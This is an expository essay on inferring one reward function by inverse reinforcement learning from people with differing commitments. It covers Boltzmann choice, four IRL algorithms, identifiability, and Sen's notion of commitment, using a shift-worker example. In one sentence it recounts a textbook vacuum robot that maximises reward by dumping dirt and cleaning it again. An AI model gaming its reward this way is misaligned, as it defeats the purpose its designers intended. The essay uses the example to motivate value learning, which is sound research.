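# Inferring one reward function from the choices of people with different commitments

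## The task: from many people's choices to one reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do. An observer records a person's behaviour, assumes that the person acts more or less sensibly in pursuit of a goal, and computes a reward function that would explain the behaviour. A reward function gives each situation and action a number, with higher numbers meaning more wanted. Economists have pursued the same aim since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields have arrived at closely related formulas.

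Most of the theory is about one person, but the data often come from many. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Drivers surely differ in how much they mind hills or traffic, yet one function worked well for them overall, though an overall figure does not show how any particular driver fared. It is less clear what a single function represents when people have different commitments, such as when one person will never work on a Saturday and another has no such rule.

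### A chooser in formulas

The usual description of someone who makes decisions over time is the Markov decision process. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, write it as a list of five things, ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states, the situations a person can be in. For a shift worker, a state might include which shifts are open this week, what each one pays and how tired the worker is.
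- A is the set of actions, such as taking the Saturday shift.
- T covers the transitions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next if the person takes action a in state s. A worker who takes Saturday will probably start the next week richer and more tired.
- R is the reward function, and R(s, a) is the number it gives to action a in state s.
- γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that are further off. With γ = 0.9 per week, a reward ten weeks away counts for about 35 percent of the same reward today.

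"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the person got there.

A policy π is a rule for acting: π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. Its value, starting from state s, is the total reward it can be expected to bring in, with later rewards discounted:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s

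Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from R and searches for the policy with the highest value. Since a table with a separate number for every state and action soon becomes unmanageable, researchers often write the reward as a weighted sum of measurable features:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + w_kφ_k(s, a)

Here φ₁ might be the pay for a shift and w₁ how much pay matters to the worker.

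A perfect maximiser would take the best action every time. Rawat and Rust point out that this is useless for statistics, because a model with one permitted action per state cannot account for two people who are in the same recorded state and do different things. The common remedy is Boltzmann choice, which makes better options more likely without making them certain. For a single decision, the probability of choosing option a is

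P(a) = exp(β r(a)) / Σ_b exp(β r(b))

where the sum runs over all the options and r(a) is the reward of option a. The number β is a consistency parameter; most papers call it the rationality parameter. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, choice is completely random at β = 0 and becomes reliably optimal as β grows without limit. Suppose that Saturday's extra pay makes that shift worth 2 units of reward more than Wednesday's. A worker with β = 0.25 then takes Saturday 62 percent of the time, one with β = 1 takes it 88 percent of the time, and one with β = 3 almost always. When today's action affects later weeks, the same formula applies with r(a) replaced by Q(s, a), the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows.

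*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites Luce's 1959 work for the formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies it with the multinomial logit model from statistics, or with the Bradley–Terry model when there are only two options. Developers still use it by default to train chatbots on people's comparisons of answers. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), these developers normally treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback.

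The randomness has more than one possible explanation. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula for a person who settles for a choice that is, on average, within some margin of the best; the wider the margin, the lower β. Economists usually assume instead that the person always picks the best option, but that the observer can't see everything the person cares about and models the unseen part as a random shock added to each option's reward. If the shocks follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the same formula results. A good fit therefore doesn't show whether a worker was careless or had reasons missing from the records, a distinction that matters a good deal when workers have commitments.

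### The inverse problem

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the reverse problem, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first methods for solving it. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out their statement of the problem in full. The task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances; measurements of what it could sense, if needed; and a model of the environment, if there is one. In the notation above, the observer has S, A, T and γ and a record of states and actions, and must infer R.

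Circumstances have to vary because a worker who only ever sees one rate of extra pay reveals only how Saturday compares with Wednesday at that rate. Sensory inputs matter because they show whether a worker turned down a Saturday shift or never saw it posted. The model of the environment covers consequences, such as whether accepting one Saturday puts a worker on the list for the next. Even with all three inputs, more than one reward function can fit the behaviour. Ng and Russell treat this as a key difficulty. The extreme case is a reward of zero for everything, which makes any behaviour optimal.

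The statement describes a single agent and doesn't specify what an observer should do with choices from a hundred agents. The easy approach is to treat all the choices as if one agent had made them.

### Why anyone wants a single function

The usual kind of machine needs an objective to maximise. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, calls this the standard model of AI, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. Goodman makes the same point about machine learning in general, where an objective function reduces a system's good and bad aspects to one number so that a program can rank candidate solutions. Suppose a function instead gave every work roster two numbers, one for each half of the workforce. The program couldn't choose between two rosters that each scored higher for a different half until somebody supplied a rule for trading one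 number off against the other, and that rule would combine them into a single number.

People could write the objective by hand, but they do it badly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again, for ever. If a system learns the objective from people's behaviour instead, its designers don't have to think of everything beforehand.

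Arora and Doshi, following Russell, argue for inferring a reward function rather than copying behaviour because a reward function remains useful after changes that make a copied policy useless. If the firm opens a night shift, past choices contain nothing about it, but weights on pay and sleep still give a prediction. Economists value the method for this reason. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and so offers little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Researchers inferred consumers' preferences under the high tax and used them to compute the effects of other tax rates.

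A larger ambition is to do better than the people whose choices supply the data. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a plan to learn from human behaviour an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, then have an AI system maximise it more capably than humans could. The essay's author thinks the plan is difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for, but it shows how much might depend on a single function.

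Russell's proposal keeps the single objective but leaves the machine unsure what it is. In Goodman's version of Russell's three principles, the machine's purpose is to maximise the realisation of human values, it is at first uncertain what those values are, and it can learn about them by observing human choices. In his own chapter, Russell writes of "preferences" rather than "values" and calls human behaviour the ultimate source of information about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the idea into cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game between a person and a robot. Both players receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function, and the robot begins with a probability distribution over what it might be. If the robot learns that the person wants coffee in the morning, it should fetch the coffee without coming to want coffee itself.

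Both players gain when the robot learns, so the person has a reason to teach it. In the paper's example, the person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Someone who slightly prefers staples would make two staples if working alone. In the best joint plan, this person makes one of each and accepts a tiny loss, because the robot then makes 50 of each, which the person prefers to 90 staples. Observed choices can therefore be meant to inform the robot as well as to satisfy the person's immediate preferences.

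The game has one human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a group of people with competing objectives only as an interesting extension. Russell lists as an open problem how a machine should decide when its actions affect several people.

### Commitments, and two assumptions

A commitment here is a person's standing resolve to act, or never to act, in some way, and others in the same position need not share it. A person might resolve to keep one day of the week holy and do no paid work on it, to keep a promise to visit a sick friend every Saturday, or to be a painter and spend weekends painting. Two workers may have the same rent to pay, the same offers and the same knowledge of what each shift involves. One may still keep Saturday free while the other does not, without either making a mistake. Goodman remarks that committing to a cause or a person gives one new reasons, for example to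 spend time with them or protect them. He draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that an act of will can create reasons where the existing ones do not settle a choice.

Fitting one reward function to the choices of people with different commitments rests on two assumptions that are easy to confuse. The maximising assumption is that each person's choices, apart from noise, maximise some reward function. The sharing assumption is that the people are alike, so whatever describes one of them describes them all.

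People may not maximise any reward function at all. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out to specify exactly what goals must be like for that to be true, and some people's goals may not meet those conditions. Goodman goes further and argues that, if Chang is right, humans do not have anything like a reward function. People also want different things, which is reason enough to doubt that they share one reward function.

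Either assumption can fail while the other holds. Suppose every worker, nine times out of ten, chooses Saturday over Wednesday, Wednesday over Monday, and Monday over Saturday. The workers are all alike, so sharing holds, but maximising fails because no fixed rewards for the three shifts can reproduce these choices under Boltzmann choice. Saturday's reward would have to exceed Wednesday's, Wednesday's exceed Monday's, and Monday's exceed Saturday's.

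The opposite case is more ordinary. A firm with a hundred workers has a scheduling program that will learn from their choices and then draw up rosters. Every week each worker chooses between a Saturday shift with extra pay and a Wednesday shift without it. The extra pay varies but is never zero. Fifty workers choose by pay alone, so they almost always take Saturday. The other fifty never work on Saturday. One of them keeps the day holy, another has a sick friend, and a third paints. The program's log records the offers and choices but not these reasons.

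Two features are enough to describe the choice: the pay for the shift, and whether it falls on a Saturday.

R = w_pay × pay + w_sat × Saturday

The second feature is 1 for the Saturday shift and 0 for the Wednesday shift. For a worker who chooses by pay alone, w_pay is positive and w_sat is zero. For a worker who never takes Saturday, a w_sat negative enough to outweigh any extra pay on offer reproduces every choice in the log. Each worker's choices can therefore be fitted by a separate reward function. A pooled fit uses one reward function for everybody's choices, as if one person had made them all, so all hundred workers must share one value of w_pay and one value of w_sat.

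## Inferring the reward function of one person

A pooled fit takes a procedure designed for one person and applies it to many people. In that procedure, the researcher chooses the features, a model of how rationally the person acts, and an algorithm, then fits the weights and checks the result.

Suppose a worker from outside the firm's hundred has no rule about Saturdays but doesn't much like them. Over 100 weeks, this worker's employer pays no premium for the Saturday shift in 50 weeks and a £20 premium in the other 50. The worker takes the shift in 6 of the weeks without a premium (12 percent) and in 25 of the weeks with one (50 percent).

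### Features and rationality

The features limit what a fitted function can express. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use highway driving as an example, with features such as whether the car has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane. They note that a driver's true reward may be easy to state in English, perhaps as personal happiness, but that this doesn't help a program compute it from the state of the road. The list of features can be quite short. Arora and Doshi describe a project that learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and used those preferences to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

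A feature list can also miss something the person cares about. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with their method, the learned policy then falls short of the expert's by at most an amount proportional to the largest piece of reward that the features leave out. For the worker, the two features from the firm's example are enough: the pay for the shift and whether it falls on a Saturday.

The researcher also has to say how choices depend on rewards. Perfect maximisation fails for this worker, who sometimes chooses each shift both with no extra pay for Saturday and with £20 extra. Someone who always takes the better shift would do this only if Saturday and Wednesday were equally good at both premiums. Both weights would then be zero, meaning that the worker cared about neither money nor Saturdays. Boltzmann choice avoids this problem but may still be the wrong model of the chooser. Skalse and Abate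 (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out which such errors each standard model can tolerate.

### Four algorithms

**Ng and Russell's linear programme.** The basic version assumes that the researcher knows the complete policy of a perfect maximiser. Suppose that rewards depend only on the state, and write a₁ for whatever action the person takes in each state. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the condition under which this behaviour is optimal:

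(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every other action a

R lists the reward for each state, P_a is the table of transition probabilities under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state to someone who keeps acting as this person does. The condition therefore requires the person's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

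These are linear inequalities in R, and the all-zero reward satisfies every one of them. Ng and Russell choose among the solutions with two heuristics. They maximise the gap in value between the person's action and the next best one, with a cap on the size of rewards, and they subtract a penalty for the total size of the rewards, which pushes most of them to zero. The problem stays linear, so standard software solves it efficiently. Another advantage is that the method describes all the reward functions that fit before it picks one. The heuristics for picking one have little justification, since people's real rewards need not be sparse or produce wide gaps. Rawat and Rust also report a later objection that methods of this kind assume the person's behaviour is clearly better than every alternative, although real behaviour is noisy and features always miss something.

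**Abbeel and Ng's feature matching.** Abbeel and Ng set aside the search for the true reward and tried to match the person's performance. They define the feature expectations of a policy as the discounted total of each feature that it produces on average:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy π is w · μ(π), where w is the vector of weights and μ(π) is the vector of feature expectations, the expected total of each feature. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value to the person, whatever the weights are. If their feature expectations are at most a distance ε apart, their values differ by at most ε, provided the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1.

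The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin is no more than ε. Abbeel and Ng prove that it always stops, after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The result is a random choice among the collected policies, made once at the start, with probabilities that bring the average feature totals close to the expert's.

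That strongly guarantees the program's performance but only weakly guarantees that it has understood the worker. Ignoring discounting, the worker's totals are 31 Saturdays and £500 in premiums. A program could match them on average with a lottery that gives a 12 percent chance of always taking Saturday, a 38 percent chance of taking it only when there is a premium, and a 50 percent chance of never taking it, though none of these three policies resembles the worker's. The same arithmetic applies when the averages come from many people. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the true reward function.

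**Maximum entropy.** Many policies can produce the same feature totals. In 2008, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing among them by the principle of maximum entropy, which favours the most random behaviour consistent with the totals and so assumes nothing further about the person. Rawat and Rust show where this leads, using the refined version that Ziebart and others published in 2010. The solution is Boltzmann choice, and the reward weights are the multipliers that enforce the match. The same weights also maximise the likelihood of the recorded choices:

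log L(w) = Σ_t log π_w(a_t | s_t), where π_w(a | s) = exp(Q_w(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Q_w(s, b))

Q_w(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) log Σ_b exp(Q_w(s′, b))

The logarithm of summed exponentials is a smoothed maximum. It stands for the value of the next state to someone who will go on choosing in the same slightly random way. The gradient, which shows how to change the weights to improve the fit, is simple:

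∇ log L(w) = observed feature totals − feature totals expected under π_w

For a single choice, the log-probability of choosing a is w · φ(a) − log Σ_b exp(w · φ(b)). Its derivative with respect to w is φ(a) minus the average of the options' features, each weighted by the probability of choosing that option. For longer sequences of choices, each round of the algorithm computes the policy by working backwards from future values, runs the policy forwards to get its expected feature totals, and moves the weights in the direction of the gradient.

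The method copes with noisy behaviour and, when rewards are linear in the features, cannot get stuck at a merely local optimum. Ziebart and colleagues applied it to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of held-out routes. The 2008 version also treated randomness in the world as if the person had chosen it, which biased it towards risk-taking. The 2010 version counts only the randomness of the person's own actions. The classic form still needs a full list of states and known transition probabilities, and must solve a planning problem in every round of fitting.

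**Bayesian IRL.** The other three methods return one answer. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return a probability distribution over reward functions, using Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

D is the record of choices. The prior P(R) represents what the researcher believed beforehand, for instance that people like being paid. The likelihood P(D | R) again uses Boltzmann choice, but each option is valued as if the person will choose perfectly afterwards, so a worse choice counts as a slip. The researcher samples from the posterior P(R | D) with a random walk that spends more time at more probable reward functions.

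A distribution over rewards suits a problem with many answers because it shows which parts of the answer came from the data. If the worker had seen only weeks without a premium, the distribution for w_sat would centre near −2, while the distribution for w_pay would be the same as the prior (assuming independent priors). A single fitted number for w_pay would not show that the data gave no information about it. Rawat and Rust add that the reward chosen by Ng and Russell's linear programme is the most probable one under a particular prior, which makes most rewards likely to be zero.

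The drawback is that each step of the walk requires solving for the best policy under a new reward function, which takes a lot of computation. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the computation by walking through values instead of rewards, because computing rewards from values is much easier than the reverse.

### Fitting and checking the worker's weights

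The worker's case is simple enough to fit by hand. If one week's shift has no effect on later weeks, Boltzmann choice gives

log( P(Saturday) / P(Wednesday) ) = w_sat + w_pay × premium

with the consistency parameter β set to 1. The basic wage drops out because both shifts pay it. The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of how many times likelier one choice is than the other. Without a premium it is log(0.12 / 0.88), or about −2, so w_sat is −2. With £20 extra it is log(0.5 / 0.5) = 0. Twenty pounds therefore raised the log-odds by 2, and each pound carries a weight of 0.1. Dividing 2 by 0.1 gives the price of a Saturday: working that day costs this worker as much as losing £20.

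Gradient ascent reaches the same weights in steps. With both weights at zero, the model predicts 25 Saturdays in each set of 50 weeks, or 50 in all, and £500 in premiums. The record shows 31 Saturdays and £500, so the gradient is −19 for w_sat and zero for w_pay, and the first step lowers only w_sat. The model then predicts fewer Saturdays in the premium weeks and less than £500, so the next step raises w_pay. The steps stop at about w_sat = −2 and w_pay = 0.1, where the predictions match the record.

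A hundred weeks is not a lot of data. The usual 95 percent margin on the £20 is about £6 either way.

The perfect match proves little, since two weights can reproduce almost any two percentages. A third premium would test the model, which predicts that the worker takes Saturday 27 percent of the time for £10 and 73 percent for £30. If the worker took hardly any Saturdays at £10, that would be evidence against the assumption that every pound counts equally.

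Arora and Doshi discuss how to check a learned reward function when the researcher knows the true one, as in a simulation. Comparing the two functions number by number is misleading because differently scaled functions can produce the same behaviour. Counting the states in which the person's policy and the learned policy differ is also a poor measure, because a single difference may ruin the task. They describe a better measure, inverse learning error, which is the difference in value between the two policies when both are scored with the true reward. Nobody knows the true reward of a real person, so researchers have to test predictions of new choices instead, like those in Pittsburgh.

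### Single comparisons and economists' models

The worker's fit left out any effect on the future, so Q was just the reward. With two options, that turns the maximum-entropy model into the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))) )

When someone compares two chatbot answers to the same question, the question is the state, the two answers are the actions, and the episode ends after the choice. Fitting a reward model to one person's comparisons is therefore IRL with a single step. The gradient is the same as before, the features of the chosen answer minus their expected value under the model. The one-step case is much easier to compute because it requires no transition probabilities or planning.

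Economists approached the many-step case differently. An early study by Rust in 1987 modelled how Harold Zurcher decided when to replace the engines of city buses in Madison, Wisconsin. Dynamic discrete choice models like this one attribute the randomness in choices to shocks that only the chooser sees. The maximum-entropy model has no such shocks, and it assumes that the chooser benefits from acting randomly.

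Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the two models coincide when the shocks are independent and Gumbel-distributed with mean zero, and the scales match. If each action's value Q gets its own Gumbel shock, the expected value of the best action is log Σ exp(Q). If a person instead receives a bonus equal to the entropy of their choice, the most they can achieve is also log Σ exp(Q). Both kinds of chooser then put the same value on every future state, so they act with the same probabilities, and no record of states and actions, however long, can show which kind produced it.

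The two fields do differ in how they calculate. Rust's method uses two loops. The outer loop tries out weights, and the inner loop solves for the values that each set of weights implies. Hotz and Miller found in 1993 that a researcher can skip the inner loop by first estimating how often people choose each action and then computing future values from those frequencies. According to Rawat and Rust, this approach is faster but less precise, because the estimated frequencies are themselves noisy.

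### What perfect data leave open

Suppose that the worker went on choosing for ever, so that the researcher knew every choice probability exactly. Would that settle the reward function? Economists call this the question of identification. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, defines it as whether the data can distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations. Here they can't, because of what choice probabilities measure:

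log( π(a | s) / π(a′ | s) ) = β( Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) )

Choices reveal only differences in reward between options. If both shifts became 100 units better or worse, the worker would choose as before, so we can't tell from the record whether the worker enjoys the job or dreads it. Adding an option to take neither shift would help, but it would reveal only how the two shifts compare with staying at home.

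The differences are also multiplied by β. The fit above set β to 1 and found weights of −2 and 0.1. With β = 2, the weights would be −1 and 0.05, and every prediction would be the same. A worker with strong feelings who chooses erratically therefore looks just like one with mild feelings who chooses consistently. The price of a Saturday is £20 either way because it is a ratio of the two weights.

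A less obvious gap opens when actions have consequences. Take any function h that gives each state a number, and change the reward to

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

This is potential-based reward shaping. The person gives up h(s) on leaving a state and collects the discounted h of the state that comes next. Along any path these amounts cancel in pairs until only −h(s₀) remains, which depends on where the person started and on nothing they did. Behaviour stays the same. (Choosing the same number for every state adds a constant to all rewards, so additive constants are a special case.)

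Suppose that a Saturday shift always leaves the worker tired at the start of the next week and a Wednesday shift never does. One account is that the worker dislikes working on Saturdays, with a penalty of 2 units. Set h to 0 for a rested week and, with γ = 0.9, to 2/0.9, or about 2.2, for a tired one. The shaped reward then has no penalty for Saturday itself, but subtracts about 2.2 units when the worker starts a week tired, whichever shift the worker then takes. The two accounts give the same choice probabilities at every premium, so no amount of data from this job can distinguish them.

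The two reward functions predict different choices if the job changes. Suppose the firm shortens the Saturday shift so that it no longer tires anyone. A worker who dislikes Saturdays will still take only 12 percent of the Saturday shifts without a premium, while one who disliked being tired will take half of them. Rawat and Rust make the general point that reward functions which predict the same past behaviour can predict different behaviour once the transition probabilities change. This weakens the main argument for inferring rewards, which was that they remain useful in new circumstances.

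*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) states that, for Boltzmann choosers, two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when they differ only by shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result from finite tables to very general spaces of states and actions, and adds that rewards can also vary in situations the person never reaches. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward function consistent with a policy. Whatever value a researcher assigns to each state, exactly one reward function will produce both those values and the observed behaviour.

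Something besides the choices has to narrow the set of possible reward functions. The 2025 paper on efficient reward identification uses priors that favour simple structure, such as a reward that a few features can express. Economists usually fix the reward of one action in every state, which they call an anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serial fiction that used quitting as the anchor, with a reward of zero. They warn that a wrong anchor still fits the data perfectly and can give wrong predictions about new conditions. The two-feature model of the worker makes a similar assumption by leaving out tiredness, so it wrongly attributes the effect of tiredness to Saturday.

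Better evidence comes from changing the circumstances. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and others that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities identify the reward up to a constant. For the worker, a few months of the shorter Saturday shift would help a lot in distinguishing a dislike of Saturdays from a dislike of tiredness. We can answer some questions without knowing the reward function. Both dislikes lead to the same forecast for a £30 premium, so a firm that only wants to set the premium can ignore the difference.

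### Separating what people want from how they choose

All of these results take the model of rationality as given. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a researcher who has to infer that model too. They split behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, and many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy.

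The worker may choose fairly sensibly and dislike working a Saturday as much as losing £20. The record fits equally well if the worker loves working Saturdays, hates money and reliably tends to choose the worse option, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. The worker may also want nothing and simply have a habit of taking these shifts at these rates, or may be perfectly rational and want only to act in exactly this way. Rawat and Rust give a reward function of this last kind, r(s, a) = log π(a | s), which just restates the behaviour as a reward and fits any record perfectly.

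The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. The reversed pair adds only a couple of minus signs. The habit needs only a description of the policy, and any pair that explains the behaviour must already contain enough information to generate the policy. The absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as the simplest explanation. The true one may well be longer, since it would have to describe a person's real biases as well as their wants. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake, and can't get them from behaviour.

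We need to assume surprisingly little about the worker. If the worker likes money, takes the better shift more often than the worse one, and splits evenly only when the two are equal, then the even split at £20 shows that the price of a Saturday is £20, without using the Boltzmann formula. These assumptions also rule out the reversed explanation and mere habit.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, develop a similar idea in general form. The researcher sets a limit on how far a person's results may fall short of the best possible, and keeps every reward function under which the shortfall stays within that limit. This requires no model of noise. If the worker values each pound equally and a Saturday costs £20, the 6 Saturdays worked without a premium cost the worker £120 over the 100 weeks, or £1.20 a week. On the reversed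 explanation, the 44 Wednesdays in those weeks were the mistakes, and the shortfall is £8.80 a week. A limit of £2 a week excludes the reversed explanation and leaves prices for a Saturday between about £16 and £23.

Kim and colleagues prove that the surviving set can only shrink as data arrive from more people, if those people all pursue the same reward imperfectly and the stated limits are correct. They also construct cases in which the maximum-entropy method stays wrong by a fixed amount while their bound on the error becomes arbitrarily small. Their approach can't exclude a reward that is the same for everything, because nobody falls short under it, so they need an extra rule to remove it.

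None of this refutes Armstrong and Mindermann, because the researcher assumed the £2 limit rather than inferring it from the worker's choices. But it does make their result less alarming in ordinary cases, where few people would dispute that workers like money and usually take the shift they prefer. The estimate depends more on the assumption when someone's choices never vary. If another worker turned down all 100 Saturdays, a limit of £2 a week would put the price of a Saturday at £16 or more, with no upper bound, and a maximum-likelihood fit would push w_sat towards minus infinity.

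## What commitments do to a person's choices

The worker who turned down all 100 Saturdays may dislike working that day, or may have resolved never to do it. Either would produce the same record, but the refusals would imply different things about what is good for the worker. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen drew this distinction in *Rational Fools* (1977), an essay against the assumption that people choose whatever benefits them most.

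Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, explain that Sen bases his argument on three motives: self-interest, sympathy and commitment. A self-interested person aims at their own welfare, which depends only on the goods they enjoy. In sympathy, a person's welfare is also affected by what happens to others. The blog post *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes Sen's example of the difference between sympathy and commitment. It is sympathy if hearing that others are being tortured makes you sick, and commitment if it doesn't make you feel worse off but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. When people act from commitment, what they choose can therefore differ from what benefits them.

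Two workers both turn down Saturday shifts to spend the day with a sick friend. The first would be miserable with worry at work. The second would have a nicer day at work but promised to visit. If a pill removed the worry, the first would take the shift and the second would still visit. Without the pill, both decline the same shifts, so an observer fits the same reward weights to both. A commitment that involves nobody else can also lead a person to choose what benefits them less, as when a painter who has resolved to paint every weekend has a bad day and would have been happier at work.

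### The last apple

Sen later described a kind of choice that looks inconsistent until one knows the reason for it. A dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the bowl, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. If x is taking nothing, y is taking a particular apple and z is taking the other apple, the guest chooses x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}.

This breaks a standard condition called contraction consistency, or Sen's condition α: someone who chooses an option from a menu should also choose it from any smaller menu that contains it. The guest chose y from the three options but switched to x when z was removed. No fixed rewards can explain this, because r(x) would have to be both higher and lower than r(y). Boltzmann choice can't explain it either, because the odds between x and y depend only on the rewards of those two options, so a second apple can't change them. A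 guest who usually takes nothing (x) when y is the only apple would still choose x more often than y when z is there too.

Shift workers can be polite in the same way. Someone may take a Wednesday shift when two are open but take Saturday when only one Wednesday shift remains, so that a colleague can have the Wednesday. A program that stores one reward for Wednesday will model this worker's choices as erratic.

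The usual fix is to redescribe the options so that taking the last apple is a different act from taking an apple while another remains. The menus then have only x in common, so the choices no longer violate condition α. In a reward function, the fix is to add a feature that equals 1 when the person takes the last of something and give it a negative weight, which treats manners like any other weighted feature.

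The problem with this repair is that a researcher who may redescribe options freely can make any behaviour look consistent. If "Wednesday when it rains" and "Wednesday when Saturday pays £20" are always different options, then no two choices ever conflict, and no choice predicts another. A sensible restriction is to allow only plain facts about the situation, such as how many apples are left, and not labels such as "the rude option". But many plain facts are irrelevant, and the researcher has to know something about manners to pick the right one. Even with this repair, nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without asking what the chooser was trying to do, which is Sen's main point.

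### Preferences that include commitments

The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks Sen created difficulties for himself by using the wrong concept of preference. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, rejects two definitions that he finds in Sen, one based on expected advantage and the other on choice. He argues that a preference is a total comparative evaluation, meaning a ranking of options based on everything the person thinks is relevant to the choice. On this view, a promise or a religious duty is one of the reasons for the ranking, and a worker who turns down £200 to visit a friend prefers the visit, all things considered.

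This suits inverse reinforcement learning rather well, because the fitted weight on Saturday only has to reproduce choices, and it can do so whether the reason is fatigue, faith or painting. But a preference defined in this way no longer measures welfare. In the case of the two friends, the fitted weight for a Saturday at work is minus £200 or worse for both workers. That might be a fair estimate of the harm to the one who would be miserable, but it isn't an estimate of harm at all for the one who would have had a nicer day at work. A firm could use the weights to predict who will accept a shift, but not to work out the compensation that would leave each worker as well off as before.

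Critics have also questioned whether total rankings are the best explanation of behaviour. Hausman defended his view against several of them in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023). Thoma's *Reply to Hausman* (2024) argues that the best explanations will often involve partial evaluations, which concern particular aspects of the options rather than whole bundles. This description fits many commitments. A worker who keeps Saturday holy may have considered only the day of the week, without comparing every possible Saturday shift with every possible day off. A reward function can reproduce that habit with a very large weight, but deciding how large to make it is a problem.

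### A refusal at every price

Suppose that a firm offers a worker 21 Saturday shifts, with premiums that rise from £0 to £200 in steps of £10, and the worker declines every one. To keep things simple, suppose too that the worker's choices between weekday shifts have already fixed w_pay at 0.1, so only w_sat is unknown. With β set to 1, the probability of the whole record under Boltzmann choice is

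L(w_sat) = Π_p 1 / ( 1 + exp(w_sat + 0.1p) )

where the product runs over the 21 premiums p. Lowering w_sat raises every factor in the product. A weight of −20, which prices a Saturday at £200, gives the record a probability of about 30 percent. At a price of £250 the probability is about 99 percent, and at £300 it is about 99.99 percent. It keeps creeping towards 100 percent and never gets there, so no finite weight fits best.

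The gradient is the observed number of Saturdays minus the model's expected number, and it never reaches zero. The record contains no Saturdays, but the expected number is slightly above zero at any finite weight, so every step lowers the weight further. Software that stops after a fixed number of steps or penalises large weights will return a finite weight, but its value depends on the stopping rule or the penalty. The worker's choices show only that the weight should be large and negative.

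A Bayesian fit returns a sensible-looking distribution, but its shape above £200 comes almost entirely from the prior. For example, two researchers might start with exponential priors for the price of a Saturday, one with a mean of £50 and the other with a mean of £500. The 21 refusals all but rule out prices well below £200 and barely distinguish between prices well above it. After seeing them, the first researcher would put the average price at about £250 and the second at about £700. The first would predict a 98 percent chance that the worker accepts a £400 premium, and the second would predict a 32 percent chance.

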